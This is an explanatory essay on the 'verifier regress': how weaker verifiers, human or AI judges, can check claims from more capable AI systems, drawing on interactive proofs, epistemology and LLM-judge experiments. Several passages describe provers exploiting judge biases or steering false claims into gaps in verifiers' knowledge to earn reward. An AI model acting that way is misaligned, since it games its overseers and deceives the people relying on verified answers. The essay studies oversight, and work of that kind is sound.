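# The verifier regress: checking claims about the world when the checker needs world knowledge

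## How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

The verifier regress is a problem in supervising AI. People increasingly want to check answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Sometimes this is easy, because checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Claims about the world are often hard to check because the checker needs so much knowledge that somebody has to check the checker, and the same problem then applies to that second checker.

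The easy case, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, has a precise theory, and the hard case is easiest to understand as a departure from it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives everyday examples of the easy case. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works, though not necessarily whether it is secure.

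### Interactive proofs

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this asymmetry as the interactive proof, and László Babai independently proposed a closely related model the same year. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover, which may have unlimited computing power, gives an answer and tries to show that it is correct. A trusted verifier with limited computing time decides whether to accept the answer. The verifier can question the prover over several rounds and choose its questions at random, so a dishonest prover cannot know in advance which ones to prepare for.

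*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the requirements in a form that suits AI models. Let $x$ be a question and $F^*(x)$ its one correct answer. Let $\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)$ be verifier $V$'s decision after questioning prover $P$ about the claim that $y$ is the answer to $x$. The verifier must satisfy two guarantees.

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. There is a prover $P^*$ such that, for every $x$,

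$$\Pr[\langle V,P^*\rangle(x,F^*(x))\ \text{accepts}]=1.$$

Soundness is the guarantee that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability $s$, the soundness error. For every prover $P$, every $x$ and every $y\neq F^*(x)$,

$$\Pr[\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)\ \text{accepts}]\le s.$$

The second formula is strong mainly because it covers "every prover", including one that has unlimited computing power and the verifier's full code and is doing its best to deceive. So the user of a sound verifier doesn't need to know how the prover works or what it is trying to achieve, which is useful when the prover is a large neural network.

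Soundness must also hold for every $x$, not just on average, so it applies to each individual question. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who gets the answer 42 from a language model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average over many questions, so Bob cannot tell from it whether 42 is right for his question.

The soundness error $s$ of a single run need not be tiny. If the verifier runs the whole exchange $k$ times with fresh random questions and accepts only when every run succeeds, the error falls to $s^k$. With $s=1/2$, ten runs bring the error below one in a thousand. An honest prover passes each run with certainty, so repetition never causes the verifier to reject it.

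Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this method lets a verifier check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory, even if solving it might take extremely long. The verifier needs only polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

### A model that proves its answers

Classical theory assumes that an honest prover exists. Amit and colleagues asked whether ordinary machine learning could produce one. They define a self-proving model as a trained model that answers a question and then proves the answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Their test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers without remainder.

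Take 212 and 159. The model answers 53. To prove it, the model supplies two multipliers, 1 and −1. The verifier then makes two tests:

- 53 divides both numbers: $212 = 4\times 53$ and $159 = 3\times 53$.
- The multipliers combine the two numbers into the answer: $1\times 212 + (-1)\times 159 = 53$.

Both hold, so the verifier accepts.

No false answer can pass both tests. Suppose a positive number $y$ passes them. By the first test, $y$ is a common divisor of 212 and 159, so it cannot be larger than their greatest common divisor. By the second, $y$ is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159. The greatest common divisor divides every such sum, so it divides $y$ and cannot be larger than $y$. The two numbers are therefore equal.

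A prover that claims 51 fails the first test, because 212 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 51. A prover that claims 1 passes the first test but cannot supply multipliers that produce 1, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The argument works for any pair of numbers and any prover, so the soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen. They measured how often the answer was correct and how often the verifier accepted the answer and its proof.

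| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers with valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and some intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the model trained on examples that contained the right answer and working multipliers. In the third, it went on to produce its own attempts, and training reinforced those that the verifier accepted. This worked but took about four million iterations. The last model also trained on the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for computing the divisor and the multipliers, and reached 96% in 100,000 iterations.

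After training on plain proofs, the model gave a correct answer that it could not prove for roughly 38 pairs in every hundred, which is the gap between the two columns. Completeness guarantees that a convincing proof exists and that some honest prover can produce it, but a trained network may fall well short of that prover. This shortfall makes Bob reject some correct answers, but it doesn't make him accept wrong ones. The share of answers the model proves therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy, which Bob can calculate without an answer key. If the model proves a share $\beta$ of its answers, it is correct on at least a share $\beta-s$ of questions.

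This early result came from a network of 6.3 million parameters that learned one function, and each new ability would need its own training run. The work later appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). The training idea is used far beyond the divisor experiment. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their method. In this technique, a program checks a language model's answers and the training rewards those that pass. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), it has driven much of the recent progress on tasks where a program can check the outcome.

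### Two conditions on the verifier

Amit and colleagues attach two conditions to the verifier.

The verifier must take less work to run than the honest prover. Otherwise it could do the prover's work itself, and the definition would be trivial. Wei's example of a task that fails this condition is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much effort as computing it. The divisor verifier meets the condition, but only narrowly for small numbers. It always performs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. For 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm needs five rounds of division, plus the extra steps to find the multipliers (−11 and 13), and the number of rounds tends to grow as the numbers get longer.

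The verifier must also be trustworthy. Amit and colleagues call it the "anchor of trust" and describe it as a simple, efficient algorithm that runs in a trustworthy environment, with a small soundness error that a person has proved by analysing its specification. Soundness is a property of the verifier alone. If the verifier has a bug, a prover that finds it can get false claims accepted, and testing the prover won't fix this. The divisor verifier is about as trustworthy as software gets, because a patient reader can follow both the program and the proof that it works.

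A verifier can be quick but unreliable, like a hastily written script, or it can be reliable but save no work, like a careful mathematician who redoes the entire calculation.

If a verifier meets both conditions, safety doesn't depend on how good the prover is. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe AI agents that write code and mathematical proofs as a statistical model that proposes candidates and a mechanical check that settles each one with certainty. Even if the model is only a "lucky guesser", in their phrase, the proofs that pass the check are valid. But the check may settle only a narrow question. For example, running a program on one input shows what it returns for that input but not for others.

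### What changes for a claim about the world

The soundness formula compares $y$ with $F^*(x)$, the fixed correct answer for a fixed input. In the divisor case, the input alone determines the answer, and the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 whatever happens in the world. Amit and colleagues extend the definition to approximate answers and to questions with several correct answers, but each extension still needs a fixed rule for which answers are acceptable.

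A world claim is one whose truth depends on facts outside the text given to the verifier. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Recommending it takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can likewise take longer than writing the essay. The first condition is therefore doubtful for many world claims.

Nobody knows a short program that separates true claims about the world from false ones in general, and Kang and Kim argue that for some empirical targets no such program can exist. Their example is a true probability, such as the real chance that a treatment works. That number is "fixed by the world", so mathematics alone cannot settle whether an estimate of it is right. A program can check how a machine derived an estimate from recorded data, but whether the data represent the world correctly is a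 separate question. The argument applies to verifiers that deliver certainty and leaves room for checks that are good but not certain. For instance, a verifier might consult an oracle, a source that it can question but not inspect, such as a database, but it would then have to trust the oracle.

Even writing a claim precisely enough for a program to test it is difficult. To test "unemployment fell last year", a program would need to know which country, which measure of unemployment, which months, and whether to use the first published figures or the revised ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found progress on expressing quantities and comparisons, but no generally adopted language for stating that a verdict on a claim is sound. The difficulty also arises in programming. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider tasks that are described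 in ordinary language and depend on a good deal of unstated knowledge about the world. They assume that translating such a task into a formal specification is impractical or impossible, so their verifier is a weaker but trusted AI model that learns from labelled examples how to question the prover.

In practice, the verifier for a world claim is usually a judge, meaning a verifier, such as a person or a language model, that decides by its own judgment rather than by a fixed algorithm. Model judges are already routine in AI training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes a method that is becoming the default for open-ended tasks such as clinical advice, in which a language model grades each answer against a checklist of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the training signal depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

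Using a judge as the verifier weakens both guarantees. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject a sound argument, which breaks completeness, or miss the flaw in a bad one, which breaks soundness. People make the same two kinds of mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) rework the theory for a fallible human verifier. They show that to keep a guarantee, somebody must supply two bounds for each check, one on how often a false claim would pass and one on how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

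Those bounds are sometimes available. Their example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet $J$ requirements and the organiser tests one at random against fixed records of rooms and speakers, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$, regardless of how the model defends it. It is hard to see how to get a comparable bound for diet advice.

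Repetition is also less useful when the verifier is fallible, because every extra round is another chance for a true claim to fail. Ten runs with the ideal verifier don't lower an honest prover's chance of acceptance, but with a fallible verifier the guaranteed chance is the product of the success rates in the separate rounds. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95% of rounds, the guaranteed chance after twenty rounds is only about 36%.

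Developers usually evaluate model judges by their average accuracy, but a prover could learn to exploit a judge's biases. Language models that grade answers tend to favour some because of their position or length, or because the grader wrote them. Zhang and colleagues therefore admit a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a bound that holds for every strategy the prover might use. Soundness requires such a bound, and high average accuracy does not guarantee one.

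Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Proposals such as debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, have made progress in limited experiments. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production.

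## How the regress arises

Suppose an AI model tells a doctor that Drug D halves the risk of stroke in people over 65. It cites a trial in which 30 of 600 patients who took the drug had a stroke, compared with 60 of 600 who did not take it. The drug and the trial are fictional.

A program can check part of the claim using only four numbers in the text. The risk was 30/600 = 5% with the drug and 60/600 = 10% without it, so it did halve in the trial. The program can also calculate the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, which runs from a 24% to a 67% reduction in risk. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although "halves" is only the best estimate.

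The answers to other questions lie outside the text:

- Did the trial take place, and are these the numbers it recorded?
- Did a random draw decide who took the drug? If doctors gave it to their healthier patients, the treated group would have had fewer strokes anyway.
- Did the people who diagnosed the strokes know which patients were taking the drug?
- How many patients dropped out? If 30 of the treated patients left and then had strokes that nobody recorded, and the other group had no such losses, the drug did nothing.
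- Have other trials of the drug found something different?

The verifier also has to know that these are the right questions, which is itself a piece of medical knowledge.

The verifier can get the knowledge it needs in four ways. It may already have it, as a stroke specialist or a language model trained on medical journals would. It can ask the prover, which takes little effort, but a prover that invented the trial can invent the details too. It can look the facts up in a registry of trials, but then it relies on whoever wrote the entry. Or it can observe, by going through the patients' files or running a new trial. Observation relies least on other people's reports, but a new trial of the same size would need another 1,200 patients, and the verifier would do at least as much work as the people who ran the original.

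### The argument in steps

1. The truth of a world claim depends on facts that are not in the text given to the verifier.
2. A verifier that lacks those facts must guess, or accept them from a source that may be wrong or dishonest.
3. To judge many such claims well, a verifier therefore needs broad knowledge and the judgment to apply it, and it comes to resemble the prover.
4. Only people and large AI models have knowledge and judgment that broad, and both are too complex for anyone to prove them reliable by inspecting them.
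5. Somebody therefore has to check the verifier's verdicts.
6. "The verifier was right to accept the claim about Drug D" is also a world claim, and judging it takes much the same facts. The argument starts again at step 1, with a new verifier.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the knowledge problem, in which the verifier must know nearly as much as the prover, so checking saves little. Steps 4 to 6 describe the trust problem, in which a verifier with that much knowledge is too complex to trust unless somebody checks it. These problems correspond to the conditions that a verifier should use few resources and be trustworthy, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, proving that a small program is correct adds no facts about strokes, while using a larger model as the judge adds facts but probably makes the judge harder to trust.

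### A model of the gaps

A small model with invented numbers shows how much damage gaps in knowledge can do. Suppose each false claim turns on one fact. The verifier knows that fact 60% of the time and then always rejects the claim. The other 40% of the time it has only the claim's plausibility to go on, and it accepts 70% of these claims. The share of false claims that pass is

$$0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28.$$

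We can add a second verifier of the same quality and accept a claim only if both verifiers do. If the second verifier's gaps and mistakes are independent of the first's, the share of false claims accepted falls to $0.28^2$, or about 8%. If it has the same gaps and makes the same mistakes, it accepts the same false claims as the first, and the share stays at 28%.

These figures assume that false claims are spread at random across facts the checker knows and facts it doesn't. A prover that can detect the gaps in the checker's knowledge will make its false claims there.

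| Verifiers | False claims that pass, if they fall at random | False claims that pass, if the prover targets the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 70% |
| Two, independent | 8% | 49% |
| Two, identical | 28% | 70% |

The 49% figure applies to a prover that confines itself to facts neither verifier knows. Training that rewards a prover for accepted claims could push it towards these gaps in the verifiers' knowledge, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because false claims earn rewards there.

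Requiring more verifiers to accept a claim also means rejecting more true claims. Suppose a verifier that lacks the fact accepts true claims at the same 70% rate, since it cannot tell them from false ones. One verifier then accepts $0.6 + 0.28 = 88\%$ of true claims, and two independent verifiers both accept only 77%. A single acceptance is still informative, because it is about three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (88% against 28%).

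All these results depend on the 60% and 70% figures. Measuring them requires a set of claims already known to be true or false, so the knowledge the verifier lacks must exist somewhere else, at least for those claims.

### Does checking need as much knowledge as answering?

The third step in the argument is the most doubtful. Finding a drug that halves the risk of stroke may mean searching through thousands of candidates, while judging one trial takes a well-informed reader and a few records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the chooser can build on whatever the rival experts agree on.

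Some claims about the world are clearly easier to check than to find. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of BrowseComp, a test of web research. Answering one of its questions can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often check a proposed answer quickly. Wei also points out that people can create the asymmetry by doing work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with good test cases, anyone can check a program without reading its code. This saves effort when many provers answer the same question, but somebody with the relevant knowledge still has to write the key for each new question.

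In Wei's essay example, by contrast, checking takes more work than writing. The example illustrates Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The prover can add a false sentence with almost no effort, but a verifier that doesn't know which sentence is false has to check all of them.

AI alignment researchers disagree about how often checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is associated with the slogan "verification is easier than generation." In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a blogger who disagrees with him about AI says their best guess is that the disagreement comes from this assumption, and that adopting it would bring their views mostly into line with his.

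For Drug D, the verifier's job seems only somewhat easier than the prover's, because it can skip the search for the drug but not the questions about the trial. Even if a verifier needed only half the prover's knowledge, it would still be far too complex for anyone to prove reliable, so somebody would still have to check it.

### Verifiers of verifiers

The regress arises even in mathematics, where checking a proof requires no facts about the world. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects, whether they are people, programs, communities or hypothetical superintelligences. We can trust a proof only as much as the verifier that checked it. That verifier may be faulty, so a second verifier has to check the first, and the chain typically ends with a single person whose inner workings nobody can verify.

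A verifier that checks itself may not end the chain because, as Yampolskiy argues, an error in it could make it certify its own correctness. For example, a program with a bug that makes it accept everything would also accept itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also shows that a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have complete certainty, but that probabilistic checking should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In the model above, this holds if the verifiers are independent and false claims fall at random. The share of false claims that pass then drops from 28% with one verifier to 8% with two, 2% with three and 0.6% with four. If the verifiers are copies of one another, adding more gives no extra assurance.

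Yampolskiy also argues that AI is unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe". A lack of complete certainty is a weak reason to think a program unsafe, because the greatest-common-divisor program can't be verified with complete certainty either, and nobody has reason to fear it. The chance of error matters more, and it varies widely. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code, which would mean 0.02 to 0.5 bugs on average in a ten-line verifier before anyone had proved it correct. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the number of faults in a large neural network.

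Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and derives a regress that never terminates. The derivation starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to self-rewriting programs and the property that a program's next version will be safe exactly when the current one is. Under some technical conditions on how the rewriting works, no algorithm can decide this for every program.

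The same reasoning applies to supervisors. If a second AI system supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on, and every supervisor also rewrites itself, no algorithm can certify in general that a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve this, because the top one always has the same problem.

The proof has little bearing on a single claim such as the one about Drug D, which involves one fixed statement and 1,200 patients. The proof covers everything a program might do, on every input and through future rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle a question about one fixed, finite structure, although the search may take impractically long.

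The result also assumes that supervisors rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to carry out any computation that the system below it can, but this does not show that it must change its own code, and developers can freeze a verifier.

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a verifier stays fast if the system has to attach a formal proof of safety to each action. The system then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

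Even an infinitely fast computer could not tell from the text alone whether the Drug D trial took place, because it would lack the necessary facts.

One of Gumbau Mezquita's smaller results does apply to claims about the world. If a verifier always inspects the same limited set of inputs, some program follows the rules on those inputs and breaks them on others. Likewise, a prover that knows which patient files the verifier will read can falsify the rest. In interactive proofs, the verifier avoids this weakness by choosing its questions at random.

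### The regress of justification

Philosophers have argued about a similar regress at least since the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the modern version with somebody who believes that Fred will die soon. If the person's evidence is that Fred has cancer, but they only have a hunch that he does, the belief is unjustified. If the evidence is a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm, the belief is unjustified because the person has no grounds for thinking that palm lines predict death. On this account, to justify a belief by evidence, a person needs justification both for the evidence and for thinking that the evidence makes the belief probable.

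The Drug D example has the same structure. A verifier needs reasons to believe that the trial recorded 30 and 60 strokes and that a trial of this design shows what the drug does. Each of those reasons needs its own support.

The chain of reasons can take three forms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* assigns each to a school. Infinitists accept a chain that never ends. At least some coherentists accept one that loops back on itself. Foundationalists hold that it stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs.

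If each verifier's trustworthiness comes entirely from the next verifier, an endless chain of verifiers seems to leave trust without a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the problem with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is a bag short, so the sugar came from nowhere. Some philosophers reply that each link still has a good explanation and that only the existence of the whole chain goes unexplained. That reply does little to help a hospital decide whether to rely on a verifier, because the hospital can run only a finite number of checks and has to act after the last one.

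Sources that support one another in a loop can still provide evidence. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as a web. For Drug D, agreement among the trial registry, the hospital files and the pharmacy's delivery records would be good evidence if nobody could easily have falsified all of them together. Two copies of one AI model that confirm each other's answers also form a loop, but their agreement is close to worthless.

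The remaining option is to stop the regress. Foundationalists disagree about how much a person must know about their own evidence. Some think the evidence only has to make the belief probable, whether or not the person has grounds for thinking it does. By analogy, a verifier could be reliable even though nobody had shown that it was. But somebody deciding whether to use the verifier needs grounds for thinking it reliable, so supervision requires the stricter standard. Descartes also looked for foundations that could not be mistaken, which supervision does not require. A verifier at the end of the chain can make mistakes, provided that somebody knows roughly how many and that a prover cannot choose where they occur.

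### The novice and the experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a human version of the knowledge problem in *Experts* (2001). In his case, a novice hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to judge the experts by, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use, and most have a counterpart among the methods for supervising AI.

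| Evidence open to the novice | Example for Drug D | Closest device |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | One expert answers every objection and the other cannot | Debate and cross-examination |
| Agreement from other experts | Most stroke specialists accept the trial | Ensembles |
| Appraisals by people who can judge experts, including credentials | A medical regulator vouches for one of the experts | A few questions to a trusted source |
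| The experts' interests and biases | The manufacturer paid for the trial | None directly |
| The experts' track records | One expert's earlier predictions came true | Tests on known answers |

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so the novice can rarely follow them to the conclusion. If one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice may still take this as a sign that the first has more expertise. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor guide, because debaters can train for them.

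Numbers can mislead as well. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. Suppose expert $X$ accepts a hypothesis $H$, and expert $Y$ then accepts it too. The second opinion counts as extra evidence for $H$ only if

$$\Pr(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts},\, H \text{ true}) > \Pr(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts},\, H \text{ false}).$$

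For a blind follower, both sides equal 1. In the model with 28% and 88%, a second acceptance from an independent verifier multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 3.1, as the first did, while one from an identical verifier leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman adds that the larger camp can be less credible if its members depend more heavily on one another.

Evidence about interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice who learns who paid for the Drug D trial therefore learns something useful without knowing any medicine.

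Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but marking an expert's past answers seems to require expertise. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. In 2000, few people could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to tell on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing. Once novices have confirmed a few experts in this way, those experts can vouch for others, so the chain of trust rests on predictions that anyone can check. Goldman calls the overall conclusion "decidedly mixed", since a juror, for instance, has no chance to look up expert witnesses' records.

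Levy replies that the novice needs expertise even to apply the tests. Well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts. Judging whether experts agree independently is harder still, because scientists routinely rely on one another's work, and telling sensible deference from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. Levy accepts that people use Goldman's tests and can acquire knowledge by doing so, but in Levy's view the tests only extend a person's existing trust to new sources. A patient who rightly trusts the medical regulator can use its opinion to choose between two experts on Drug D, but one who trusts a fraudulent website can apply the same test and end up further from the truth.

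Track records seem most likely to withstand this objection, since the crowd in Santa Fe needs no astronomy to see an eclipse. But they work only when the truth eventually becomes plain, and no single patient ever finds out whether Drug D works. In the trial, 95% of the treated patients and 90% of the others had no stroke, so a patient who takes the drug and stays well has learned almost nothing about whether it works.

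## What happens when a judge lacks the knowledge

In the model of the gaps, a verifier rejects false claims when it knows the relevant fact and guesses when it doesn't. Several experiments have measured how well this describes language models that grade answers. They vary whether the judge could have answered the question itself and whether it receives a reference answer to grade against.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

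Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 hard questions about business and finance, each with a full answer. Writing and checking each one took about an hour. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and collected 1,200 responses by having six language models answer all 200. Three people marked each response, and a response with any error counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

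Five of the six models then graded the responses. The measure of success is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judge and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted as many responses as it actually did but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most answers are wrong. If 80% are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

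The table gives kappa for judging one response at a time, split by whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | No reference, judge knew the answer | No reference, judge didn't | Human reference, judge knew the answer | Human reference, judge didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
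| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did far worse on questions they couldn't answer, and Yi did badly on both kinds. With a human-written reference, three of the judges agreed with the experts at least as well on the questions they had got wrong as on those they had got right (last two columns). This suggests that the judges struggled because they lacked the answers, not because those questions are harder to grade.

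These mistakes tend to favour the prover. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Giving the judges a reference answer reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human ones. The 85% is a maximum, not a typical rate.

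### Reference answers in place of knowledge

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge the same responses better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them. Having GPT-4o write its own references didn't make up the difference, because on the questions it got wrong, its references were wrong too.

The reference lets the judge compare two texts instead of checking an answer against the world. This takes careful reading but hardly any knowledge of accounting, because that knowledge came from the professionals who spent an hour on each question.

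Much newer and faster judges show the same effect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "System-1" decision models, meant as quick substitutes for language-model judges. With a reference, 11 of them reached 90% to 93% accuracy on JudgeBench and were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus and from GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

But a reference has to be correct, and that is also a claim about the world. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They also measured how bad references affect a judge. The figures cover questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and are averaged over the judges.

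| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Judging was worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. Who wrote a correct reference mattered much less, since the margins of error for the top two rows overlap. An expert can therefore check a model's draft instead of writing an answer from scratch, which probably saves time but still requires an expert.

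A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In a set of 624 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading against references wrongly accepted only 5 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the reference left out a valid answer. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may mean only that the reference's author didn't think of it.

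The problem gets worse as the number of acceptable answers grows. On a set of instruction-following tasks, one of the decision models scored 50% with a checklist of requirements and 28% with a reference. News summaries have the same problem, because an article has many good ones. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges a correct summary as a reference and asked them to find errors in another. The judges did no better with the reference than without it (0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is chance).

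### A frontier judge without the answer

GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly, and a current model would presumably do better. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested whether better models still have this problem, using the recent frontier model Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models.

The test used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or how many papers passed some threshold. A program computed the exact answers from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups, ranging from relying on memory alone to being able to query the database. Of its 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. The judges graded the answers with no help, with the material that the answering system had retrieved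 (up to eight passages, plus any database queries and their results), or with the computed answer.

| Judge | Kappa with no help | With retrieved material | With the computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Opus judged answers almost perfectly when it was given the computed answer. Without it, Opus accepted 11% of wrong answers and rejected 31% of right ones, so only about 62% of the answers it accepted were correct. The retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages aren't enough to determine a median over hundreds of papers. Opus failed almost completely on comparisons between materials and on trends over time, where its kappa was at most 0.09.

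Without the computed answer, the small judges were close to useless. Both gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right 4.2% of the time. They belong to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, which probably made its mistakes harder for them to detect. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges wrongly accept their own answers more often than those of other models. A reference can replace knowledge, but the judge still has to compare numbers correctly, and the small judges fell well short of Opus even with the computed answer.

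Worryingly, Opus without help was worst at catching the mistakes of the best of the six systems, which could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Han and colleagues' figures imply that it also accepted about 84% of the best system's right answers. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8, compared with about 6 across all six systems.

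When Opus saw the queries and their results, it caught some errors, such as a mean in place of a median, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 26%. With the computed answer, that share fell to 0.8%.

These questions are an extreme case, because no model could remember statistics that somebody has to compute from thousands of records. But Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary documents. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price per square foot in one of them.

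Paying for a better judge did not make up for lacking the source. The most expensive of the three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of claims with known errors, the best score without the source was 0.587, and the worst score with it was 0.775. On one task, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it could find with the whole text. Each claim seems to need only a small piece of knowledge, but someone or something has to find the right piece.

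A judge that lacks the necessary knowledge can do harm if a system acts on its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work on instruction-following tasks using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements that the model met fell from 84% to 70%, and further rounds lowered it more. Asking the model to revise with no feedback raised the share to 87%. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory of judges failed, but this result does not depend on the theory.

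### When the judge disagrees with the reference

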